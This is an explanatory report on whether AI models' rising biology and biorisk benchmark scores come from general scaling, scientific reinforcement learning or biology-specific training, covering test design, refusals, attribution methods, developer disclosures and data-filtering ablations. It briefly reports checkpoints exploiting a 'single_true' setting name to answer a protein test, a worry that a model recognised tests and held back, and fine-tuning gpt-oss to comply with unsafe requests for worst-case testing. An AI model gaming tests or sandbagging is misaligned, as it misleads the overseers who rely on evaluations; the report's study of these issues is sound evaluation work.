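# Did a model's biology scores rise through general or biology-specific training? What outsiders can tell

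## What does it mean to say that a biology score rose because of general or targeted training?

A biology evaluation tests what an AI model knows about biology or what it can do with that knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests on their new models and publish results in system cards, which accompany a model and describe its training, tests and safeguards. They run the tests because a model that can find the mistake in a failed experiment may help a scientist develop a drug, but may also help someone make a biological weapon.

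Scores on these tests have climbed quickly. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) gathered results on about ten public tests and found that models scored mostly below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them on most tests two years later. Anthropic reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year on a test of virology troubleshooting.

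A model's biology scores may have risen because the developer trained a bigger model on more data of every kind, trained it on many kinds of science problems, or deliberately selected biology text and tasks for training. All of these can produce the same score in a system card, and developers rarely publish the comparison runs that would tell them apart.

### The tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory work with viruses. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped to develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which combine text with an image. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the model has to pick the likely causes or remedies. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. That score is probably low partly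 because SecureBio, the non-profit that designed the VCT, requires a model to select every correct answer in its multiple-response tests.

LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark), which the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, is broader. It covers a biologist's routine work, such as finding papers, reading figures, querying databases and handling DNA sequences. ProtocolQA is its section on laboratory procedures. The question writers took published protocols, introduced an error into each, described the bad result and asked for the correction. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder successor to the whole suite, with more than 1,900 tasks.

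OpenAI wrote TroubleshootingBench for its own assessments. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, PhD scientists transcribed 52 protocols they had personally used and wrote three questions about each, based on realistic mistakes. Twelve other experts then took the test. OpenAI treats their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for a model.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge, not practical skill. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 1,273 on biology, that are close to dangerous knowledge but don't contain it. They say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

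Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real danger than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it targets hands-on know-how that is rarely published. They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. Developers nevertheless use even the weaker tests for both of the purposes above. When Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, it advertised a ProtocolQA score of 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 0.74 for Sonnet 4 and above a human baseline of 0.79. OpenAI uses a rewritten ProtocolQA in the biological threats section of its system card. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to raise a score that its competitor, or its own safety staff, will treat as a warning.

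### The stages of training and the three candidate causes

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each word, or fragment of a word, from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model learns some biology even if nobody selects biology texts for it because, as Anthropic points out, the text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions about the subject.

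Later training starts from the pretrained weights. Developers show the model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, better than it suits biology. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life-sciences team, told a conference in May 2026 that the field often has "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train against, as reported in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* (2026). But Laurent and colleagues were able to write programs that verify answers to certain DNA-sequence questions, even where many different answers are correct.

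The candidate causes of a rising score fall into this scheme as follows.

General training is all training that nobody chose for its biology content. Its main form is scale, which means using more weights, text and computation. Scaling happens mainly in pretraining, although developers have also enlarged their reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics and code.

Scientific reinforcement learning happens in the later stages of training. Its tasks come from many sciences, which may include biology. A model might get better at biology through this training because it practised biology problems, or because it practised physics problems and became more careful with evidence and calculation.

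Biology-specific training, also called targeted training, uses text, examples or tasks that someone chose because they are biological. A developer can do this at any stage, by giving biology papers extra weight in the pretraining text, adding biology tasks to reinforcement learning, or training a finished model further on biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the last of these.

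The boundaries between these categories are blurry. If a developer licenses a large archive of scientific journals, the archive will include a great deal of biology. Whether training on it counts as targeted depends partly on why the developer wanted the archive, but the journals' effect on the score is the same either way. A full explanation of the score therefore needs evidence of the developer's reasons, from company records, and evidence of the data's effect, from training runs.

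### Rising scores without new skill

Sometimes a score goes up although the model has learned no biology at all.

Elicitation covers everything outside the weights that affects a score, including the prompt, web access and other tools, the number of attempts, and the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers. Changing these conditions can raise a score more than switching to a new model. On a set of biochemistry questions, OpenAI measured 30.97% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 32.32% for its successor GPT-5.5, a gain of 1.35 points. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI runs with roughly ten times as much computation for answering, scored 39.26%. If the extra computation is the only difference between the two versions of GPT-5.5, it added about seven points, roughly five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

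Tools also affect scores. Laurent and colleagues found that web search and code execution raised scores substantially on several groups of tasks, and that on DNA-sequence work the tools removed much of the difference between competing models. OpenAI calls its GPT-5.5 results a lower bound because better prompting or longer runs might raise them. In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort. To compare two models, a reader therefore needs scores obtained with the same settings, but score tables seldom list the settings.

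Refusals are a particular problem in biology because developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and many test questions resemble such requests. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses ten, and gets 60 of the other 90 right. Its raw score is 60%. Its refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions it answered, is 67%. For one set of laboratory questions, OpenAI also reports the score with every refusal counted as a success, which would be 70% in this example. If a successor has the same knowledge but refuses nothing, its raw score will be about 67%, provided the refused questions were no harder than the rest. Anyone comparing only raw scores would mistake that seven-point rise for a gain in knowledge.

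Safeguards outside the model can lower its scores. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on, the system handed some biology tasks to a different model, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic thought this had probably lowered the results. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABLE, its test of how well models operate specialised biological software, but got so many refusals that it could draw only limited conclusions.

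Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. WMDP and LAB-Bench are public, so their questions can end up in a later model's pretraining text by accident. The correct protocols behind ProtocolQA's questions are also public, so a model that has memorised the original can notice the altered step without understanding why it matters. OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench to avoid both problems. Its procedures are not available online, and when an expert had adapted one from a publication, OpenAI required changes to at least several steps.

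Changes in grading are the easiest of these effects to overlook, because a test often keeps its name. AI Frontiers reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had scored 78% on ProtocolQA, just under the human experts' average of 79%. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI turned 108 of the ProtocolQA questions into open-ended ones and had 19 scientists with doctorates answer them. Every model it compared scored below the scientists' consensus score of 54%. Because the question format changed, the lower scores don't show that OpenAI's models became worse at troubleshooting. Laurent and colleagues saw a similar drop when they tested the same current models on LAB-Bench and LABBench2. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2, depending on the model and the type of task, which they attributed to open answers and more realistic materials.

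A real gain in skill can exist alongside these explanations, which can make it look larger or hide it. But checking them comes first, because it makes little sense to divide a seven-point rise between general and targeted training if it came from a longer reasoning budget.

### Attribution as a comparison with a missing run

Suppose the rise is real. To say that biology data caused it is to say that the model would have scored lower if the developer had trained it without that data. Researchers can test this with an ablation, in which they remove or change one ingredient of training, hold the rest fixed, train again and compare the scores. For most commercial models, the developer either never trained such a comparison model or never published the result, so outsiders cannot check the claim this way.

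A developer who trains a comparison model "without the biology data" has to decide whether to replace that data. If the developer only deletes it, the comparison model trains on less text, which may explain part of its lower score. If the developer replaces it with computer code, the experiment measures the value of biology data relative to code. Both designs are sensible, but they can give different results.

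A larger difficulty arises when two ingredients change together, as they usually do from one generation of models to the next. For example, a developer might enlarge its training run and also add biology data. Developers rarely train all four possible models, but the invented scores below assume that this one did.

| | No added biology data | Added biology data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller run | 30 | 35 |
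| Larger run | 40 | 55 |

The old model scored 30 and the new one scores 55. Biology data accounts for either 20% or 60% of this 25-point gain, depending on whether it is added before or after the training run is enlarged, and both figures are correct. Adding the data to the smaller run raises the score from 30 to 35, which is 5 of the 25 points. Adding it to the larger run raises the score from 40 to 55, which is 15 of the 25.

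The figures differ because scale and biology data reinforce each other. Scale alone adds ten points and biology data alone adds five. The remaining ten points of the 25-point rise (55 − 40 − 35 + 30) appear only when both are present. This might be because a small model may memorise biological facts without being able to reason from them, while a large model without biology data may reason well but lack the facts.

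The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide such a joint gain. It averages an ingredient's contribution over every possible order of adding the ingredients. Biology data adds 5 points when it comes first and 15 when it comes last, so its average is 10. Scale adds 10 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes last, so its average is 15. The two averages sum to 25, the full gain, whereas the contributions of each ingredient added first sum to 15 and those of each ingredient added last sum to 35. However, biology's Shapley value of 10 matches neither of the two comparisons in which only the biology data changes, which give 5 and 15. The Shapley value is a convention for sharing credit, and it splits the joint 10 points equally because the rule treats both ingredients alike, whatever happened inside the models.

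So "how much came from biology data" has no answer until someone specifies the comparison, and the right comparison depends on the decision at hand. An official considering whether to ask a developer to leave biology data out of its next large run needs the fifteen-point figure, since the large run will go ahead anyway. Someone worried about a small laboratory adding biology data to a small model needs the five-point figure. The Shapley average suits neither especially well, though it may be adequate for summarizing where a developer's progress has come from.

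Thresholds make attribution even harder. Suppose a developer tightens its safeguards once a model scores 50. In the example, neither ingredient alone raises the score to 50, so both were necessary and it is pointless to ask which was the real cause. If the threshold were 38, scale alone would have been enough.

The reverse can also happen. Ho and Berg found that most public biology tests had become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to improve much. On a saturated test, scale and biology data look like substitutes. Suppose a model scores 60 with neither, 90 with scale alone, 88 with biology data alone and 92 with both. The biology data then raises the score by 28 points if added first and by two if added last. A developer could truthfully report that removing the biology data from its large model lowered the score by only two points, and a reader might wrongly infer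 that the data had taught the model very little, when the difference was small largely because of the test's ceiling.

With three ingredients (scale, scientific reinforcement learning and biology-specific training), a complete table has eight models, one for each combination, and the Shapley average covers the six orders in which the ingredients can be added. Training each model at the size of a leading commercial one is expensive, so probably nobody will fill in the whole table, and most real evidence compares just two models.

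### Why the answer matters

People who write about biological risk often think that dangerous skill is a side effect of general progress. Anthropic came close to saying this in a September 2025 article, which described leading language models as generalists, "not usually specialized for biological applications", and called it surprising how far their biological knowledge had "scaled up as models have improved". AI Frontiers argued more directly that because models are approaching doctoral level in other sciences, we should expect the same in virology. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) observed that trends on evaluations in other domains seem to line up with those in biology.

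This is reasonable evidence, but it shows only that the scores rose together. Biology scores would also rise in step with mathematics and physics scores if developers were collecting training tasks for every science at once, and none of these three documents includes a comparison run that would rule this out. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) makes a related claim that is easy to mistake for the same one, that the capabilities that drive scientific progress could also serve misuse. That claim is about what a skill can be used for and doesn't address how the model acquired it.

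If the side-effect claim is right, a developer that keeps improving its models has few ways to hold back their dangerous biological skill. It can filter the most hazardous material out of the training data. Li and colleagues warn that users may restore such knowledge by training the model further, and they propose removing it after training instead, which is called unlearning. The developer can also leave the skill in place and restrict access to it. OpenAI has planned to reserve its most helpful models for vetted institutions, and Anthropic passes biology requests that it considers dual-use, meaning usable for good or harm, from Claude Fable 5 to another model. Refusal training is another such restriction, because it limits what users obtain without removing what the model knows. Otherwise the developer can only slow down, which means giving up improvements in every other field as well as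 in biology. The claim also implies that any company that reaches the same general level will get the same biological skill, including those with no interest in biology and no staff to test for it.

If developers trained for the skill, they could instead have left the biology tasks out or kept them to harmless topics, so outsiders can fairly ask who decided to train for it and what tests came first. There are signs that both companies made such decisions. OpenAI calls its GPT-Rosalind series "purpose-built for life sciences research". Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) refers to heavy investment in making Claude the most capable model for scientific work, though some of that investment may have gone into software connections and other tools rather than training. SynBioBeta reports that Kauderer-Abrams described Claude Opus 4.6 as the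 first Claude model to undergo extensive biology training, and said that his team put most of its effort into teaching Claude to match or exceed human experts across the life sciences. This is a trade publication's report of a conference talk, so it carries less weight than a system card would, but Kauderer-Abrams runs the work he was describing.

A gain can also be both a side effect and the result of a developer's choice. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on life-science data and says that it did not specifically train the model on virology or on the creation of biological threats. If so, any gain on a virology test would be a side effect of biology training rather than of general progress, and OpenAI could have avoided it by not training the model on biology. Kauderer-Abrams at Anthropic acknowledged the same connection when he said, in SynBioBeta's paraphrase, that a model that improves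 at designing complex medicines also acquires dangerous knowledge. A developer in that position did not aim for the hazard but could foresee it, and can test for it before release.

Anthropic described language models as generalists in September 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Anthropic's general account and Kauderer-Abrams's description of Opus 4.6 may both be accurate for the models of their time. If so, a claim about why "Claude" is good at biology has to specify the version.

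## What do developers now say about biology in their training?

OpenAI and Anthropic seldom mention biology when they describe how they trained a model. The word doesn't appear in the training sections of the system cards for two of their 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. The companies reveal more in a summary that European law requires, in remarks about why particular scores changed, and in one product release that works almost like an experiment.

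### What the training sections contain

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its flagship in September 2026. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three short paragraphs long and doesn't mention biology or any other field of knowledge. OpenAI says there that it used diverse datasets, filtered them, and taught the model through reinforcement learning to reason before it answers.

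Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists its training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by other AI models). The only aim Anthropic gives for the later stages of training is to align the model's behaviour with Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have.

| | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 5 |
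|---|---|---|
| Biology data in training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Biology's share of the data | Not given | Not given |
| Biology tasks in reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Biology scores during training | Results for pre-release checkpoints, no series over time | Highest score across several snapshots |
| Ablation of biology data | None in the training section | None in the training section |

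The companies may have done biology-specific training even though their training sections don't mention it. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is clearly better at coding than its predecessor, yet its training section doesn't mention coding either. The omission is easier to prove in OpenAI's case. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes the company as saying that Astra combines advances in computer use with "targeted training for professional environments", but the card's training section leaves this out. Since OpenAI omitted targeted training that it advertises elsewhere, the absence of biology from that section is no evidence either way.

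OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, is somewhat more specific. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text. The public datasets include "scientific and technical content", and the websites that OpenAI crawled include academic, research and patent repositories. These hold a great deal of biology, so Astra almost certainly trained on some. But OpenAI doesn't mention biology or give its share of the text. The summary is compatible with biology making up 0.1 percent of 10 trillion tokens, which is 10 billion, or 10 percent, which is a trillion.

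The summary also gives only a rough idea of scale. The form offers three size ranges for text, and the top one starts at 10 trillion tokens, so a developer that doubled its training text from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens would tick the same box both times. NVIDIA reports more than 20 trillion tokens for one of its models with downloadable weights. That is a tighter lower bound, but a total doesn't show how much of the text was biology.

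OpenAI does acknowledge some targeted training in the summary. It used "specialized internal and third-party models" to generate data for "targeted training objectives", including in domains where specialised data is scarce, and it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real knowledge work. Both descriptions could cover biology, but they could also cover other specialist fields, such as tax law. The uses OpenAI lists for the generated data, such as reasoning, coding and safety, are types of task, not subjects.

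A model can also gain biology skill from synthetic data that an earlier model generated. OpenAI says that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 all generated training data for Astra. If a developer trains one model heavily on biology, as Kauderer-Abrams said Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, and then uses that model's answers to teach a successor science in general, the successor may pick up some of the biology skill. The developer could still truthfully say that it selected no biology tasks for the new model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says whether this has happened.

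It also matters whether a model was built from an earlier one. OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so the pretraining run, the data and the later training may all have changed since its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says that every later member of the Gemini 3 Pro family is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Two members of that family could come close to a matched pair, meaning two models that differ in a single known ingredient, if Google also states exactly what training each new member received. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it includes more information than previous cards, and that Google DeepMind hopes fuller information about the training dataset will help other developers.

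### Scores that developers have but don't publish

Both OpenAI and Anthropic test biology skill while a model is still in training. OpenAI mentions this in passing while explaining why it is retiring a test of protein binding. In the test, the model is given five candidate proteins but not told how many bind to a target. Some interim checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, inferred that only one did from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI gives no scores for those checkpoints.

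Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Sonnet 5 and says that trends during training generally inform its decisions about risk. A series of such scores would show when a gain appeared, for example during pretraining or only after reinforcement learning began, but Anthropic publishes only the highest score across the snapshots.

That is a sensible choice for safety purposes, because Anthropic wants to estimate the most the model can do. It is less suitable for comparing models. Suppose five snapshots are equally skilled and random error moves each score by about two points (one standard deviation). The highest of the five scores will, on average, be 2.3 points above the snapshots' true level. If the developer tested an equally skilled predecessor only once, the new model would appear, on average, to have gained 2.3 points. That is more than the gain from GPT-5.4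 Thinking to GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's biochemistry questions.

Other developers disclose no more about their training data. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the year to the 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies were most opaque about. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, so companies have considerable freedom in what they reveal. The article *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, about the June 2026 launch, listed training data and methods among the things Anthropic had not disclosed.

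### What developers say about causes

In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic is unusually direct about where any cyber skill in the model came from. It says it didn't optimise the model for cyber capabilities, and that any such skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". It makes no similar claim in its findings on biological risk, where it compares Sonnet 5 with earlier models and assesses how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

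Anthropic's statement about cyber skill shouldn't be applied to biology. In it, the company makes a claim about its own conduct, which it is well placed to know, and a claim about what produced the skill, which it qualifies with "likely" and doesn't support with a comparison run. The lack of a matching sentence on biology is also weak evidence. Anthropic may have left it out because it had trained Sonnet 5 on biology and the sentence would have been false, or because cyber skill was the more pressing topic in the summer of 2026.

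In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI attributes "a very large jump" in some of the model's biology scores mostly to safety training, and credits neither general nor biology-specific training. Astra refused more questions on some tests than earlier models did, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a success in its adjusted scores. The effect was largest on 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific about hard-to-find laboratory know-how. Astra scored 63% before the adjustment and 90% after.

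Eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, which makes it possible to check this explanation. It is the newest of OpenAI's life-sciences models and is available only to organisations that OpenAI approves. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data and no further tuning. OpenAI changed only how much the model will answer and who may use it. The percentages OpenAI published for the Gryphon questions imply the following counts.

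| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 60 | 38 | 47 |
| Refusals, including deliberately incomplete answers | 16 | 4 |
| Raw score | 63% | 78% |
| Score with refusals counted as successes | 90% | 85% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 86% | 84% |

The raw score rose by 15 points although the weights were identical, while OpenAI's adjusted score fell by five points. Only the refusal-corrected score stayed roughly constant, as it should when the model's knowledge hasn't changed. This fits OpenAI's account of Astra's jump, at least on this one small test. An outsider who saw a 15-point gain in a model sold for biology could easily attribute it to biology training.

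OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover every change in Astra's scores. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint and corrected the results for refusals. Astra's 57.8% on the VCT was the highest score SecureBio had seen, but on another of its tests, World Class Bio, Astra scored 59.2%, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. OpenAI doesn't explain the lower score. Results for its next release were also mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the blogger thezvi notes that scores fell slightly on tests of whether a model could help novices and rose slightly on tests of more advanced skills. He also worries that the model may have recognised the tests and held back. So a developer can improve a model in general without raising all of its biology scores.

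GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had extra life-science training and GPT-Rosalind-6 had none, yet Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 did much better on all three life-science tests OpenAI used to compare them. It scored 49.6% against 28.9% in medicinal chemistry, 37.7% against 16.7% in analysing genomic data, and 61.3% against 44.0% on tasks that working scientists contributed. These are OpenAI's own results, using the largest reasoning budget it tried.

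A developer evidently doesn't need a separate biology stage to reach such scores. But outsiders still don't know how much biology training Astra received. OpenAI may have moved the data it once added at the end into the main training run, or Astra's greater general ability may have been enough on its own. Nothing OpenAI says about Astra's training favours either of these main possibilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) has the same gap. It reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, without calling on specialised biology models. "Intrinsic" here means that the ability lies in the model's weights rather than in an outside tool. The term leaves open whether general or biology-specific training produced that ability.

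OpenAI argues, with decent evidence, that memorised training data cannot fully explain the results. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reports that in one experiment, researchers asked GPT-6.2 to write new sequences for unpublished protein structures. Laboratory tests showed that 123 of the new proteins bound to their targets, and 38 of those matched only 30–50% of the original sequence. This is strong evidence against simple copying. But a model trained on a huge number of protein sequences might also produce working new ones, as specialised protein models do. HeadTopics reports a similar criticism, that memory and generalisation are hard to tell apart because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which biology data it used.

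### Errors in disclosures

Developers also make mistakes when describing their own training. In the changelog of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected its earlier description of which data from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it had used to train the model. The error was probably honest, since Anthropic corrected it publicly. A developer could much more easily misjudge how much biology text it used, because ARC-AGI-1 is a single, well-known dataset, while biology text is scattered through trillions of tokens and someone has to decide which documents count as biology.

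Developers have also had to correct published test results. Astra's score on SecureBio's World Class Bio was originally 61.6%. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered it to 59.2% on 30 October because the first figure came from a run with web search, which the comparison models had not had. For eight weeks, the card showed Astra 6.0 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, when the gap without web search was 8.4 points. OpenAI had already revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because of a configuration error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 needed corrections within two days of publication, partly because several charts had the wrong model names.

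### Products, hiring and data deals

Outsiders can also look at what the companies spend money on and what they sell. OpenAI has offered its GPT-Rosalind models since April 2026, and Infobae names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the customers. Anthropic sells Claude for Life Sciences and has been hiring biologists and building laboratories. The capabilities chapter of its Sonnet 5 card has a life sciences section with six tests in areas such as bioinformatics, structural biology and protocol troubleshooting. That chapter also covers coding and office work, and is separate from the chapter on weapons risk.

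All of this confirms that the companies have a commercial motive to train models on biology. But a biology product is weak evidence of such training. OpenAI sold GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-6 under the same name, although only GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had an extra stage of biology training.

Launch figures are weaker evidence still, because they often concern science as a whole. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a result on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench Science and calls the model state-of-the-art in science. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 opens by claiming improved mathematical and scientific reasoning. If such claims point to any particular kind of training, it is reinforcement learning on scientific tasks, and they would be equally true of a model that had improved mainly in physics.

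Data deals between AI companies and biology laboratories are also hard to interpret because the company may be using the data to test a model's biology skill rather than to train the model. OpenAI says that it obtained private training data from third parties in "a diverse set of domains", without naming the suppliers. The biology suppliers it does name, in the Astra system card, provided material for tests. Velocity Bio, which runs laboratory measurements for drug discovery, contributed unpublished results on 411 variants of a human protein. Dyno Therapeutics developed a protein-prediction test that Anthropic also uses. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) points out that, for GPT-6.2, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict what an experiment would show.

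Even when a model certainly received biology training, the size of the investment is weak evidence of the training's effect. A team of biologists could work for a year on training tasks and raise a score 20 points above what a larger general run would have achieved without them, or only two points above it. Kauderer-Abrams's description of Opus 4.6 is the most direct public evidence that a leading developer put extensive biology training into a general-purpose model, but it doesn't show how much that training raised the model's scores.

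## How much do biology scores depend on the biology text a model reads in pretraining?

The most direct way to find out how much biology text helps a model is to train on less of it and see how far the scores fall. Several groups have published such experiments. Removing nearly all the text on a hazardous topic clearly lowered scores on that topic, while OpenAI saw no effect from halving some of its biology data. We should expect both results if a model learns most from the first documents it reads on a subject and progressively less from later ones.

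### OpenAI's halved datasets

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the model's pretraining text, reusing a filter built for the earlier model GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

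To see how halving the biology data affected gpt-oss, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with private weights. The two models score about the same on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, so the researchers expected it to do better on biology.

Refusals could have spoiled this comparison. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers therefore gave both models the same extra round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for complying with unsafe requests. With refusals out of the way, gpt-oss's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect. (Most of their paper concerns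 a different experiment, in which they used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology.)

This is the only published comparison of its kind on a model close to the frontier, but the design is weak because o4-mini differs from gpt-oss in more than its biology training text. If gpt-oss had an unrelated advantage worth five points in biology, it would hide a five-point loss from the missing text.

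GPQA is an imperfect measure of general ability too, because it includes biology questions. If the missing text also lowered gpt-oss's GPQA score by a few points, the researchers would have underestimated the loss in biology, because they judged its biology scores against that reduced general score.

Finally, the change was small. OpenAI halved several datasets, but ordinary web pages also contain biology, so the total amount of biology text in pretraining fell by less than half. The researchers mention that restoring the filtered documents might improve gpt-oss more than their reinforcement learning did, since many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

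### Removing a topic almost completely

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of ablation that is missing for commercial models. Researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the text for all but one.

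The researchers' filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted them from papers that the makers of WMDP, a test of knowledge close to weapons development, had collected as examples of such knowledge. The strong version of the filter drops every document that contains two or more of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which had more scientific and instructional text. In the weaker version, a second model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it considered harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

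| Score (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Guessing would score 25% on either WMDP test. In the second version, researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on this version. When the prompt included all four options, the same models kept at least half of their lead over guessing, perhaps because they could compare the answers and rule some out.

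General ability hardly changed. The score on one general test, LAMBADA, rose by seven points under the weaker filter. In that test, models predict the last word of a passage, and removing virology papers is unlikely to have helped with that directly, so two training runs can apparently differ by several points for incidental reasons. The drop in WMDP scores is more convincing because it appeared with all four combinations of filters that the researchers tried. It was 6 to 9 points on the multiple-choice version and 10 to 12 on the other.

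The size of the loss also depends on which questions the researchers count. They found 405 WMDP questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and left them out of the multiple-choice results above. On those 405 questions, the strong filter lowered the score from 73% to 49%, a much larger drop than on the remaining 868. Picking out the plausible option probably takes some knowledge of biology too. On the full test, the score fell from 53% to 40%.

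O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer exam questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents screened for hazardous biology. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points.

So the loss was probably a real loss of knowledge, but two features of the experiment made it large. The filter's list of terms came from a collection that includes papers that WMDP's questions were based on, so it targeted text the test draws on. The researchers also added scientific text to the final stage of training, partly to help the unfiltered model do well on WMDP.

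### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on the full data and the other on a filtered version. A classifier removed documents with harmful information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers replaced them with others.

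Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Results in mathematics were noisier, improving at some filter settings and worsening at others.

Anthropic's model lost 2.9 points, much less than O'Brien and colleagues found, but it also had a smaller lead over guessing to begin with. Anthropic's filter removed 33% of that lead, compared with 42% and 50% for the two filters in the table above on multiple-choice questions. The experiments agree fairly well, although Anthropic's covered all four kinds of weapon and the company doesn't state how much text it removed.

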